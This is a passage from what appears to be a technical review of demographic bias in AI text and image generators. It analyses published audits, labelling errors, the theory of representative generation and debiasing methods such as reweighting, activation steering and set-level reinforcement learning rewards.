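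Some of these errors may be correct readings. If a narrative has no name, title or pronoun that reveals the gender in the prompt, the labeller is right to answer "none", even though the check counts this as a failure. It would be worse if the labeller guessed gender from the occupation, because labelling an ungendered nurse "female" and an ungendered mechanic "male" would add its own stereotypes to the count. Overall accuracy can't reveal this, so the evaluator would need to compare the labeller's accuracy on male and female nurses, and on texts with every gender clue removed.

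### Personas for 41 occupations

Designers and market researchers use language models to invent personas, which are short profiles of imaginary customers or workers. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium for personas in 41 American occupations. Every request went into a fresh session and called for a form with seven fields, including name, gender, ethnicity and biography. The researchers counted the gender and ethnicity fields and compared them with 2023 workforce figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). They generated 10,000 personas per occupation with each model, except DeepSeek, which produced 1,000. (The paper gives the total as over 1.5 million, but these numbers multiply to about 1.27 million.)

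For a given occupation, the models usually generate the same kind of person each time. The table shows the most common group's share in the median occupation.

| Model | Most common gender | Most common racial or ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% |

Real occupations are more mixed by gender. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. Entropy averaged 0.66 in the workforce, equivalent to a split of about 83 to 17, but only 0.15 for Mistral, equivalent to about 98 to 2.

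The repeated gender is usually the majority gender in the real occupation. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini's software developers were 85 percent women, compared with 20 percent in the workforce.

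Whether the models show too many women overall depends on the calculation. Averaged over occupations, they show slightly too many. But the paper's pooled regression estimates that the share of women is 6.1 points too low in an occupation with a typical gender mix, even though separate regressions find too many women for three of the four models. When most occupations are almost entirely male or female, a few occupations switching from one to the other can change such averages a lot, so the results for single occupations are more informative.

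On average, the personas underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9 relative to the workforce, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Some occupations had much larger gaps. For example, Gemini made 99.9 percent of housekeepers Hispanic, and across the four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points above the real share.

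The figure for White workers needs a large correction because the BLS counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. If 100 workers included 50 who were White and not Hispanic, 30 who were both White and Hispanic, and 20 who were Black, the BLS would report 80 percent White, 30 percent Hispanic and 20 percent Black. A model that copied this workforce exactly but gave each persona one label would produce 50 percent White, 30 percent Hispanic and 20 percent Black, and would appear to underrepresent White workers by 30 percentage points.

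The models gave fewer than 1 percent of personas more than one label, so the real comparison also has this double-counting problem. Gaps between two sets of non-overlapping shares should add up to about zero, but the four average gaps add up to −11 points. Double counting probably explains around 11 points of the 31-point gap for White workers. It also weakens the paper's claim that the models almost completely erase mixed-race people. The gap mostly reflects Hispanic workers who also report a race, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. The shortage of Black workers is harder to explain this way, since few Hispanic Americans report their race as Black.

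The audit used one prompt, and the companies have since withdrawn some of the models. Like Gadhia and colleagues, the researchers treat the workforce figures as a description, not a target. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) objects to targets set without justification, much as Smith and colleagues do, but applies the objection to text evaluations such as Stanford's HELM test suite.

### Stories about people at work

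When Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, for stories about workers, 82 percent of the main characters were male. The ten newer models in their study wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, and typically made 65 to more than 80 percent of the characters female. Women were at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men were in 5.

The order of the occupations changed much less. The researchers ranked them by the share of men in the stories and compared the ranking with workforce data and with a survey in which people rated how male or female each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For all ten models, the stories matched the survey more closely than they matched the workforce data. For GPT-4o the difference was small, 0.57 against 0.54. Part of the difference may arise because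 the BLS groups related jobs, so that "writer" and "author" share one workforce figure but have separate survey ratings.

GPT-4o also wrote stories about animals, and only 7 percent of the gendered characters in them were feminine. An evaluator who tested it only on stories about workers would report too many women and miss the shortage of feminine characters in its animal stories. Finkley and colleagues had expected that developers adjust their models for stories about doctors and flight attendants but not for stories about animals. The contrast in GPT-4o's results fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

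Chen, Zhan and colleagues also suspect post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. GPT-2 XL is weak evidence for this because it also differs from newer models in size and data. Gadhia and colleagues ran a better test on OLMo 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. For prompts that left gender open, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of post-training as before it, and 3.1 times as high after the last. If half the characters in some occupation were women before post-training, about 76 percent would be women after it.

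The size of the first jump is uncertain, since the original model can't follow instructions and had to continue a first-person text instead. The later stages shared the same prompts, and the rise between them is within the margin of error. The differences between occupations were far larger than the effect of training. By the study's estimates, a version of the model that made half of its artists women would make 89 percent of its secretaries women, but fewer than 1 percent of its carpenters.

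Not every audit finds a large skew. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender gap of only about 2 percent across 25 occupations, but gaps above 10 percent for ethnicity. With the paper's correction method, Claude wrote 12 stories about women and 12 about men for each of 21 occupations. If it had picked each story's gender independently with equal probability, it would have split the 24 stories evenly for only about 4 of the 25 occupations. The model must have balanced the stories as a set, so this result is weak evidence of what someone who asks for a single story will get.

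### Representative generation in theory

While these audits measure what existing models do, *Representative Language Generation*, by Peale, Raman and Reingold, studies what any generator could achieve. It builds on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan described in 2024. An opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent then reveals valid strings one at a time, so that each one eventually appears. After each reveal, the generator must produce a new valid string. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some generator succeeds whenever the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even though it may never identify the opponent's language.

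Such a generator could be given pictures of many animals and produce only cats. Peale and colleagues therefore have it output a probability distribution at each step, and require each group's share of that distribution to match its share of the distinct examples so far, within a tolerance $\alpha$. With a tolerance of 0.05, a generator given 75 biographies of men and 25 of women must write about women between 20 and 30 percent of the time. The shares must match from the first step, but the generator may produce invalid strings for a while. It could match the shares by repeating its examples, so the difficulty is matching them with strings that are both new and valid.

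The paper proves three kinds of guarantee, from strongest to weakest.

| Guarantee | The number of examples needed may depend on | Possible for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | neither the true language nor the order of examples | any finite list of languages and finitely many separate groups |
| Non-uniform | the true language | any numbered list of languages and finitely many separate groups |
| In the limit | the true language and the order of examples | any numbered list of languages and of groups, which may overlap, under a condition on small groups |

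For separate groups, the paper also shows when the uniform guarantee is possible. A string is safe if it is valid in every candidate language that fits the examples so far. When a group has no unseen safe strings left, the generator must give it a share of zero. This breaks the condition if any such group makes up more than $\alpha$ of the examples, or if the combined share of these groups is too large for the other groups to absorb. With four groups and a tolerance of 0.1, suppose three groups with 8 percent each run out. The fourth group would have to absorb 24 percentage points but may exceed its share by only 10. The *group closure dimension* is the largest number of examples after which either failure can still occur. If it is finite, one more example is enough for the generator to succeed from then on. *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation* (2025), which extends the theory,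 calls the groups that have run out "scarce".

To meet the weakest guarantee, the generator looks for candidate languages that fit the examples, lie inside every earlier candidate that fits, and have enough unseen strings to match the group shares. It draws from the last such candidate on its list. Once the true language qualifies, the last qualifying candidate lies inside it, so everything the generator produces is valid.

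### What no generator can do

Requiring a generator to represent just two groups can make a uniform guarantee impossible. Suppose every candidate language contains all the negative whole numbers, and the candidates differ only in which positive numbers they contain. A generator that ignores groups can produce negative numbers forever without making a mistake. But if negative and positive numbers are the two groups and the opponent reveals only positive numbers, a representative generator has to produce positive numbers too. For some lists of candidates, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee that those positive numbers are valid.

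With infinitely many small groups, even the weakest guarantee can fail for a generator that knows the true language. For example, with a tolerance of 0.5, the opponent could reveal groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another. After the third group, the generator has seen 14 strings, and 8 of them (57 percent) belong to that group, leaving the generator no new strings to produce from it. The generator must either repeat a string or give the group no share, and the same happens at the end of every later group. The condition on small groups in the table rules this out.

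The last obstacle is computational. At each step, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator only has to check a finite number of times whether a particular string belongs to a particular language. *Representative Language Generation* proves that no such procedure works in general once group shares matter, even if there are only one language and two groups and the procedure can also check group membership. This is because a finite number of checks can't determine whether a group still has infinitely many valid strings or is about to run out.

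### How far the theory is from real models

The theory assumes that every example is valid, that the groups stay fixed, and that someone can always tell which group a string belongs to. Real training text contains errors, and the labellers described above make mistakes. Text that states no gender can be its own group, but a representative generator would then have to leave gender out about as often as its examples do. The theory also counts distinct strings, so a biography that appears on a thousand websites counts once.

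The guarantees also don't describe how developers train a model. A proof that a generator eventually succeeds doesn't show that it will do so within a practical number of examples, a question that *Language Generation* (2025) studies for several standard kinds of formal language. Commercial models also go through post-training, which can move their output away from the group shares in their data. In the text that OLMo 3's developers used for the first stage of post-training, mentions of the 15 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues studied were mostly male, and words for women were only 7.7 percent more common overall than words for men. Yet the model wrote about women more often afterwards. A representative generator would have stayed close to its examples, including their skew.

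## Judging published audits of image generators

Three audits from 2026 show how much a published figure depends on the choices described so far. One covers two commercial systems, another compares five generators in English and German, and the third tracks Stable Diffusion across four versions.

### Neutral prompts on two commercial systems

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures using four prompts that mean almost the same thing. Each model produced 400 pictures per prompt, and DeepFace labelled all 3,200. The table gives the share labelled as women.

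| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| all four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Across both systems, 61.5 percent of the people were women, but that figure describes neither system. GPT's own average is not much more informative, because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Without the "someone" prompts, men would make up 85 percent of the people it generated instead of 71 percent.

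Balestrio does not report checking the gender labels by hand, but the Gemini figures limit how many women DeepFace could have missed. DeepFace labelled 93.7 percent of the Gemini set female. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it recognised only 76.5 percent of women, and at that rate it could not have reached 93.7 percent without also mistaking many men for women, which it rarely does. It must therefore have recognised nearly all of Gemini's women. Balestrio noticed that these women often wore visible makeup, which may have helped.

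GPT's figures are less certain. If DeepFace recognised 76.5 percent of the women in GPT's images, the true share of women for "a person" would be about 47 percent, close to an even split. For "a human being" it would still be about 1 percent.

DeepFace also labelled 96 percent of the people White, and none of Gemini's 1,600 people Black or Asian. Balestrio measured skin colour separately, with a program that picks out the skin in each face, adjusts for the lighting and finds the nearest shade on the Monk scale, where 10 is the darkest. For "a person", Gemini averaged 5.1 and GPT 3.5. Balestrio suspects that makeup explains part of the difference. DeepFace may also have labelled some Latino or Middle Eastern people White. Only human labels could show which explanation is right.

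### Five generators in two languages

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested five older generators on 151 occupations. They wrote 1,057 prompts in English and German and generated four images per prompt with each model, or 21,140 in total. FairFace labelled the faces. The share of White faces rose in German for four of the five models:

| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
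| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

DALL-E 3 may have changed so little because OpenAI's system rewrites German prompts in English before generating an image. Whether the rise in White faces in the other models is a fault depends on the target. Equal shares would mean 25 percent White faces in either language, but matching Germany's population would require more.

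The results for gender are harder to interpret. German job titles have a gender, and the plain prompts used the masculine form, such as "Buchhalter" for an accountant. With these prompts, Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced more than 80 percent men. Yet Klassert and colleagues report that most categories of work were closer to an even split in German than in English. In construction and maintenance, for example, the share of women was 14 percent in English and 30 percent in German. Some of the German prompts used the feminine form, which specifies a woman. The researchers left these prompts out of one bias score but don't state whether they also left them out of the category shares. If they included them, those prompts alone could account for the entire difference in construction and maintenance.

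That bias score is the average distance between the share of each gender and one half. DALL-E 3 scored best, at 0.195, and the researchers conclude that no model reached the level expected from a random generator. But they assumed that a random generator's shares would vary by about 10 percentage points, whereas shares based on four images vary by about 25. If they calculated the score separately for each prompt, a generator that picked each gender with equal probability would score about 0.19, so DALL-E 3's result could be almost entirely due to chance.

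Klassert and colleagues also asked visitors to a website to compare the models. Visitors saw up to four images from each of two models and voted on which set was less biased, which looked better and which fitted the prompt better. They converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system used to rank chess players. DALL-E 3 was rated least biased but lowest in image quality. Based on the more stable version of the ratings, voters should judge it less biased than Playground about 77 percent of the time.

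These votes don't measure how close each model comes to equal shares, because the researchers defined bias relative to "existing societal expectations". There were also only 459 comparisons, with about 25 in English for each pair of models. That is too few to support Midjourney's six-point lead over DALL-E 3, which corresponds to winning 51 percent of the time.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains the company's own figures for DALL-E 3 and its successor, the image generator built into GPT-4o. For prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", the people DALL-E 3 drew were 86 percent male and 90 percent White. The people its successor drew were 79 percent male and 67 percent White.

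OpenAI's DALL-E 3 figures differ greatly from those of Klassert and colleagues, who found about as many women as men and only 43 percent White faces. They also labelled 23 percent of the faces Indian, while OpenAI reports none among individuals. Differences in the prompts, the labelling and the product version may all have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did. A statement such as "DALL-E 3 shows 90 percent White people" is therefore not much use without a description of the test.

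OpenAI also generated 20 images for each prompt and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender. For GPT-4o, only 46 percent did, so for most prompts all 20 images showed the same gender. If every prompt had the overall mix of 79 percent men and 21 percent women, only about one prompt in a hundred would produce 20 images of the same gender. The overall mix instead comes from combining a set of prompts that nearly always produce men with a smaller set that nearly always produce women.

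The company wrote that its data don't imply a single "correct" balance, but that it would use these measures to track progress. Its later cards don't include them. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how well the systems block images that break the company's rules, but give no group shares. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives scores for image quality and editing and lists safety policies, but it gives no group shares either.

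AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) leaves part of the evaluation to customers, telling them to define and measure for themselves how well the company's image generator works, including how fair it is. It also warns that the generator lacks information about real demographic distributions, such as that of French Foreign Legion soldiers in the 1960s.

Outside audits therefore matter more for the newer OpenAI and Google systems, but these audits go out of date quickly. Successors to both systems that Balestrio tested in January 2026 have since come out.

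### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer* has the most systematic design of the three audits. The researchers chose 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, and wrote five prompts for each, from "a photo of a surgeon" to "a headshot of a surgeon". Each of four Stable Diffusion versions produced 20 images per prompt, or 100 per occupation and 8,000 across all versions. DeepFace labelled 76.4 percent of the images male.

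The paper's title is right on some measures and wrong on others.

| Version | Men | Average distance from an even split | Average shortfall of women against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

The newest of the four versions does best on the overall share of men and on the comparison with American workforce figures. It is no better than the oldest at keeping each occupation close to an even split. It drew more women as teachers and social workers, but 98 percent of its pilots were men, up from 80 to 88 percent in the earlier versions.

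The paper's abstract gives the shortfall of women as 20 to 46 points "on average", but the upper figure comes from the historically female occupations alone. Across all 20 occupations, the range is 20 to 31 points.

The researchers also ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 images for each of five occupations, and reported 68.5 percent men. A share of 100 images has to be a whole percentage, and their figures for the five occupations average 70 percent. They describe these as the occupations for which Stable Diffusion's images were most stereotyped. Choosing them for that reason would favour any other model in the comparison.

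### Checking the labels

When Doh and colleagues tested DeepFace, it missed almost half of the women in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and about a quarter of those from version 3.5 Medium. The next table uses DeepFace's accuracies for each version to correct the audit's shares of men. The last column shows the average of the workforce figures the audit used.

| Occupations | As labelled | Corrected, 3.5 accuracies | Corrected, 2.1 accuracies | Workforce |
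|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 76% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Historically male | 95% | 94% | 91% | 80% |
| Historically female | 58% | 45% | 17% | 19% |

Images of the historically male occupations show too few women whichever accuracies are right. The result for the historically female occupations is much weaker. The researchers call the male majority in those images "statistically overwhelming", but it disappears under either correction, and with the 2.1 accuracies the images nearly match the workforce.

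If DeepFace hardly ever labels a man as a woman, it would have to label more than half of the women as men to create the overall male majority by mistake. In the historically female occupations, mislabeling just over 15 percent of the women would be enough.

The comparison between versions is also fragile. As labelled, 3 Medium shows 7 points fewer men than 2.1. If each version is corrected with the closest available accuracies, 2.1 shows 56 percent men and 3 Medium 61 percent, so the improvement becomes a decline. (Doh and colleagues tested 3.5 Medium, not 3 Medium, so this is only an illustration.)

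In the audit's own hand check, a researcher agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 random images, which is evidence against the largest correction. The margin of error on that agreement rate runs from roughly 87 to 99 percent. If the 2.1 accuracies applied to the whole audit, agreement on 48 or more images would happen in about one of every 3,000 such checks. With the 3.5 accuracies, it would happen in almost three of every ten, so the check can't rule them out.

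The paper doesn't report the direction of the two disagreements. If both were women whom DeepFace labelled male, the best estimate of the male share would fall to 72 percent, and if both were men labelled female, it would rise to 80 percent. Even if every error were a woman labelled male and the error rate were at the top of its margin, men would still make up about 63 percent of the images, so the overall male majority looks real.

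But the check is weak evidence of how well DeepFace recognises women, because a random sample of these images contains few women. DeepFace would have labelled only about 12 of the 50 images female. If it also missed two women, it recognised 12 out of 14, or 86 percent, with a margin of error from about 60 to 96 percent. The true rate could therefore be above or below the break-even point for the historically female occupations.

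### Why the two tests might disagree

Both tests could be accurate for their own images. Doh and colleagues cropped each picture to the face before running DeepFace, while the audit included pictures of people at work as well as headshots. A tight crop may remove hair and other cues, or make it harder for DeepFace to find the face.

Race explains less. Doh and colleagues used equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women, and DeepFace did worst on Black women, who are probably less common in the audit's images. But DeepFace recognised only 56 percent of the White women from version 2.1 as women. Applying that rate to women of every race would still reduce the audit's male share to about 58 percent.

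The hand check may also have overestimated DeepFace's accuracy. A researcher who can see a whole picture may rely on clothing or tools, and might assume an unclear figure on a building site is a man. The researcher labelled each image and then compared the label with DeepFace's, but it is unclear from the paper whether DeepFace's labels were hidden during the labelling.

Images without a clear face may also have skewed the results, because the audit ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a label even when it finds no face. The paper states that faces were detected in all the images, which would be surprising given that Lyu and colleagues' annotators couldn't determine a gender in one picture in eight. If an eighth of the audit's images were unusable and DeepFace labelled all of them male, the male share of the rest would be 73 percent. This error would be modest, but it would add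 to the error from any women that DeepFace missed.

### Labels that would settle it

Running FairFace on the same images would be an easy first step, since it recognised nearly all of the women on whom DeepFace did so badly. If the two programs gave similar shares, large errors by DeepFace would be much less likely.

Human labels would be better evidence than DeepFace's. At least two people who haven't seen DeepFace's labels should label the images independently, with an "unclear" option. They should concentrate on images that DeepFace labelled male, because any missed women are among them. DeepFace labelled about 2,300 images male in the historically female occupations, and men lose their majority there if more than 13 percent of those images show women. Labelling 400 of them at random would measure that percentage to within about 3 points. A smaller sample of the images labelled female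 would check that DeepFace rarely labels men as female.

Comparing the versions requires a separate sample from each. About 300 images labelled male per version would be enough to estimate each male share to within 3 or 4 points, which is probably precise enough to tell whether the 7-point improvement is real. The researchers haven't released the images, but they published their code and settings and used fixed seeds, so others could regenerate them on an ordinary graphics card.

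### A checklist for reading an audit

A Fairness Card would record most of what a reader needs, but few audits come with one. These eight questions cover the main risks.

| Item | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What share would count as fair, and where does the figure come from? | Women are about 29 percent of American janitors and 89 percent of housekeepers. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 46 percent for "cleaner". |
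| Groups | Who has no category? | Klassert and colleagues report four ethnic groups, and Latino is not one of them. |
| Prompts | Are they neutral, and would other wordings give the same result? | A masculine German job title may be a request for a man. |
| System version | Which version did the evaluators test, when, and through which product? | Balestrio used the companies' programming interfaces, so the shares may differ in their apps. |
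| Sample | How many images are there for each claim? | *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares wordings using 20 images each. Near an even split, chance alone moves such a share by about 11 points, and the reported variation between wordings averages 10 to 13. |
| Labeller | Did anyone check it on these images, separately for each group? | Klassert and colleagues relied on earlier research for FairFace's accuracy. |
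| Correction | Did the evaluators adjust the shares for labelling errors? | None of the three audits did. |
| Uncertainty | Does the margin cover labelling errors and the choice of prompts, or only the number of images? | The margin printed for the 76.4 percent is 75.1 to 78.7, which isn't even centred on it. The number of images alone gives 75.5 to 77.3. |

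## Changing the shares a model produces

Developers who want different group shares can reweight the training data, discard some of the outputs, rewrite the prompt, alter the model's internal activity during generation, or train the model further with rewards. All of these methods can bring shares closer to equal on tested prompts but can go wrong on others.

### Reweighting the training data

If only a tenth of the people in the training pictures are men, a developer can make each picture of a man count for more. Choi and colleagues do this without labelling anyone's gender. Besides the large, skewed dataset, they use a reference dataset that has the desired shares and can be much smaller. A classifier learns to tell which of the two a picture came from. If $c(x)$ is the probability it gives to the reference dataset, the weight of picture $x$ is

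$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)} = \gamma\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{bias}}$ are the picture's probabilities under the distributions that the reference and skewed datasets were drawn from, and $\gamma$ is the ratio of skewed to reference pictures in the classifier's training data. The generator then trains as usual, except that its error on each picture counts in proportion to that picture's weight.

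Suppose the skewed dataset is 90 percent women, the reference is half women, and the classifier is given equal numbers of pictures from each, so $\gamma = 1$. The reference supplies $0.5/(0.5+0.9)$, or 36 percent, of the women, so each woman in the skewed dataset gets a weight of $0.36/0.64 = 0.56$. It supplies 83 percent of the men, so each man in the skewed dataset gets a weight of 5. In 1,000 skewed pictures, the 900 women have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 men.

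Choi and colleagues tested this split on celebrity photographs. A GAN trained with the weights produced 52 women and 48 men in a sample of 100, while one trained only on the reference photographs produced no recognisable faces. That sample is small. In Teo and colleagues' re-test, the weighted GAN still produced 69 percent women, though the two set-ups may have differed.

With this method, each man in the example counts as much as nine women, but the generator still has only 100 men to learn from. Choi and colleagues warn that other features vary less as a result, and their pictures were also slightly worse overall.

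### Discarding pictures until the shares fit

A service can also leave the model alone and throw away the surplus. If group $a$ has share $\pi_a$ and target $t_a$, the service keeps each picture of that group with a probability proportional to $t_a/\pi_a$. For every picture it keeps, it must generate on average

$$\max_a \frac{t_a}{\pi_a}$$

pictures, so the group furthest below its target, in proportion, sets the cost.

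Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate pictures of people in 200 occupations. FairFace labelled 56.6 percent of the faces White and 3.4 percent Black. To reach 20 percent for each of five racial groups by discarding pictures, a service would have to generate $0.20/0.034$, or about 5.9, pictures for every one it kept. It would keep every picture of a Black person but only 6 percent of those of White people. A group with a share of 0.5 percent would raise the number generated to 40 for every one kept, and discarding pictures cannot add a group that the model never draws.

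Selection also concentrates labelling errors in the rare group. Suppose a labeller correctly identifies 90 percent of Black people and mislabels 2 percent of everyone else as Black. If 3.4 percent of the people are actually Black, nearly four in ten of those it labels Black would belong to another group.

(Some methods with similar names have a different aim. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism*, switch the attribute partway through generation to make it harder to recognise in the finished picture.)

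### Adding attributes to the prompt

The easiest method is to pick a group at random and add it to the request, so that "a doctor" becomes "an Asian woman who is a doctor". If the image model follows the prompt, each group's share of the images will match the random draw, even if the model itself is skewed. The service doesn't need access to the model's internals. A vaguer version adds the same phrase to every request, such as "from diverse gender / racial groups", so which groups appear still depends on the image model.

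Adding words to a prompt corrects only the attributes those words name. A service that adds only gender may get the share of women it wants but little variety among them, as with the blond civil engineers in Park and colleagues' test.

### Steering the model while it draws

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps. At each step, its cross-attention layers let the words of the prompt influence each part of the picture. Gaintseva and colleagues' method, EquiSteer, changes the output of those layers without retraining the model.

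The researchers first run 126 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach". From the differences in the layers' activity they compute a steering vector for each gender, a direction that makes that gender more likely. For each new request, EquiSteer then works as follows:

1. A gate measures how strongly the early activity points along each steering vector. If any value is above a threshold, the prompt probably states a gender, and the model draws the picture normally. The threshold is halfway between the averages for prompts that state a gender and prompts that don't.
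2. If the prompt seems neutral, the program picks a gender at random, with equal probability.
3. At every layer and step, the program removes the part of the activity that points along any of the gender directions, then adds the chosen one.

If $h$ is a layer's output, the last step replaces it with

$$h' = (I - UU^{\top})\,h + \alpha\, s_a,$$

where the columns of $U$ span the gender directions, $s_a$ is the chosen steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength typical of prompts that state that gender.

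The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, based on CLIP's labels for 1,000 pictures per profession. Weak Guidance is an earlier method that also needs no retraining.

| Group counted | Original model | Weak Guidance | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among CEOs | 3.0% | 38.9% | 48.3% |
| Women among technicians | 0.7% | 16.4% | 37.5% |
| Men among teachers | 22.2% | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| Men among nurses | 0.7% | 3.9% | 43.2% |
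| Average distance from 50%, eight professions | 40.3 points | 16.7 points | 5.1 points |

On two newer models, SDXL and SANA, the average distance fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points and from 47.3 to 9.7.

Scores for image quality and for following the prompt barely changed. On SDXL, for example, the prompt score went from 26.51 to 26.75. The researchers measured these scores on 30,000 pictures from a general set of captions. Many such captions mention a man or a woman, and the gate should not change the pictures made from those, so the scores are weak evidence of how good the altered pictures of nurses and technicians look.

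### Steering each person separately

Steering a whole picture shifts everyone in it toward the same demographic group. A group of White women may become a group of Black men, which improves the average over many pictures but leaves each picture uniform. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* presents a method that steers each person separately.

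The model draws the first few steps normally. By then its attention maps, which record how the parts of the picture relate to one another, already show roughly where the people will be, and a small network outlines them. The program gives each outlined person one of eight combinations of race and gender at random. For the next six steps, it runs the model an extra time per person, with the prompt shifted towards that person's combination. The combined update is

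$$v = v_0 + \lambda \sum_i M_i \odot (v_i - v_0).$$

Here $v_0$ is the model's ordinary update and $v_i$ is the update with the prompt shifted for person $i$. The outline $M_i$ confines the change to that person, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the change is.

The researchers compared their method with four others, generating 4,500 pictures of two to four people with each. Of the four others, Embedding Arithmetic changed the racial mix most. It shifts the prompt for the whole scene. The table gives the results for FLUX.1-Dev.

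| Measure | Original model | Embedding Arithmetic | Separate steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety within a picture (0 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between a racial group's share and 25% | 56 points | 6 points | 22 points |
| Match with the prompt | 0.321 | 0.236 | 0.318 |

Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where variety rose from 0.55 to 0.83. Predicted aesthetic scores hardly changed on either model. In the human study, raters found the new pictures more diverse than the original model's in 88 percent of comparisons and were about evenly split on which followed the prompt better.

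The overall shares were still uneven. A gap of 22 points means that one racial group made up either 47 percent of the faces or less than 3 percent, but the score doesn't show which. On FLUX.1-Dev, the share of the more common gender fell only from 80 to 75 percent, although the program assigned men and women equally often, so the steering must often have failed to change a person's gender. The method also increases the time needed to generate a picture of three people from 7.8 to 14.6 seconds.

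### Rewarding variety across a set

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring pictures one at a time can't reward variety. For example, if a labeller gives each face a probability for each of five racial groups, the probabilities add up to one for every picture, so their total can't favour one picture over another.

MultiMaxPO, the method that Onoda and colleagues propose, scores a set of pictures together. If $r_d(x_i)$ is the labeller's score for group $d$ on picture $x_i$, the set's score is

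$$G = \sum_d \max_i r_d(x_i).$$

A picture gets credit for a group only if it raises the set's best score for that group, so another White face gets almost no credit and the first Black face gets a lot. A set of five clearly White faces scores about 1, while a set with one clear face from each of five groups scores about 5.

If every picture belongs to exactly one group and group $d$ has share $q_d$, the expected score for a set of $k$ pictures is

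$$\sum_d \left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right],$$

which is highest when all the shares are equal. With sets of five, an extra percentage point is worth about 25 times as much to a group at 3.4 percent as to one at 56.6 percent.

The closest rival is Fair-GRPO, from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*. It generates $N$ pictures for a prompt, counts the number $N_k$ in each group, and bases the reward for a picture from group $k$ on

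$$\log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}.$$

If 12 of 16 pictures show men, each picture of a man gets a reward of $-1.1$ and each picture of a woman gets $+1.1$. A group that doesn't appear in the 16 pictures gets no reward, and a group with a share of 3.4 percent would be missing from 57 percent of such sets. MultiMaxPO can still reward the picture that comes closest to a missing group.

Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with both kinds of reward, using their own version of the counting method. The training prompts asked for the face of "a person", and CLIP labelled the images. They then used FairFace, which they had not used in training, to label 3,200 pictures of people in the 200 occupations.

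| Group | Original model | Counting | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.6% | 47.7% | 27.2% |
| Latino | 23.8% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Asian | 10.4% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| Indian | 5.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| Black | 3.4% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

MultiMaxPO came much closer to equal shares overall, but the share of Black people remained less than half its target and the share of Latino people rose further above its target. The paper's fairness score is 1 for equal shares and 0 if everyone belongs to one group. By FairFace's labels, MultiMaxPO's score averaged 0.77 over three training runs, compared with 0.49 for the original model, 0.56 for counting and 0.74 for Weak Guidance.

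Weak Guidance lowered the score for following the prompt from 0.222 to 0.156. MultiMaxPO left it almost unchanged at 0.225 and slightly raised the image quality scores. On FLUX.1-dev, where training used an eighth as many pictures per step, the fairness score rose less, from 0.39 to 0.58.

### Attributes that the prompt rules out

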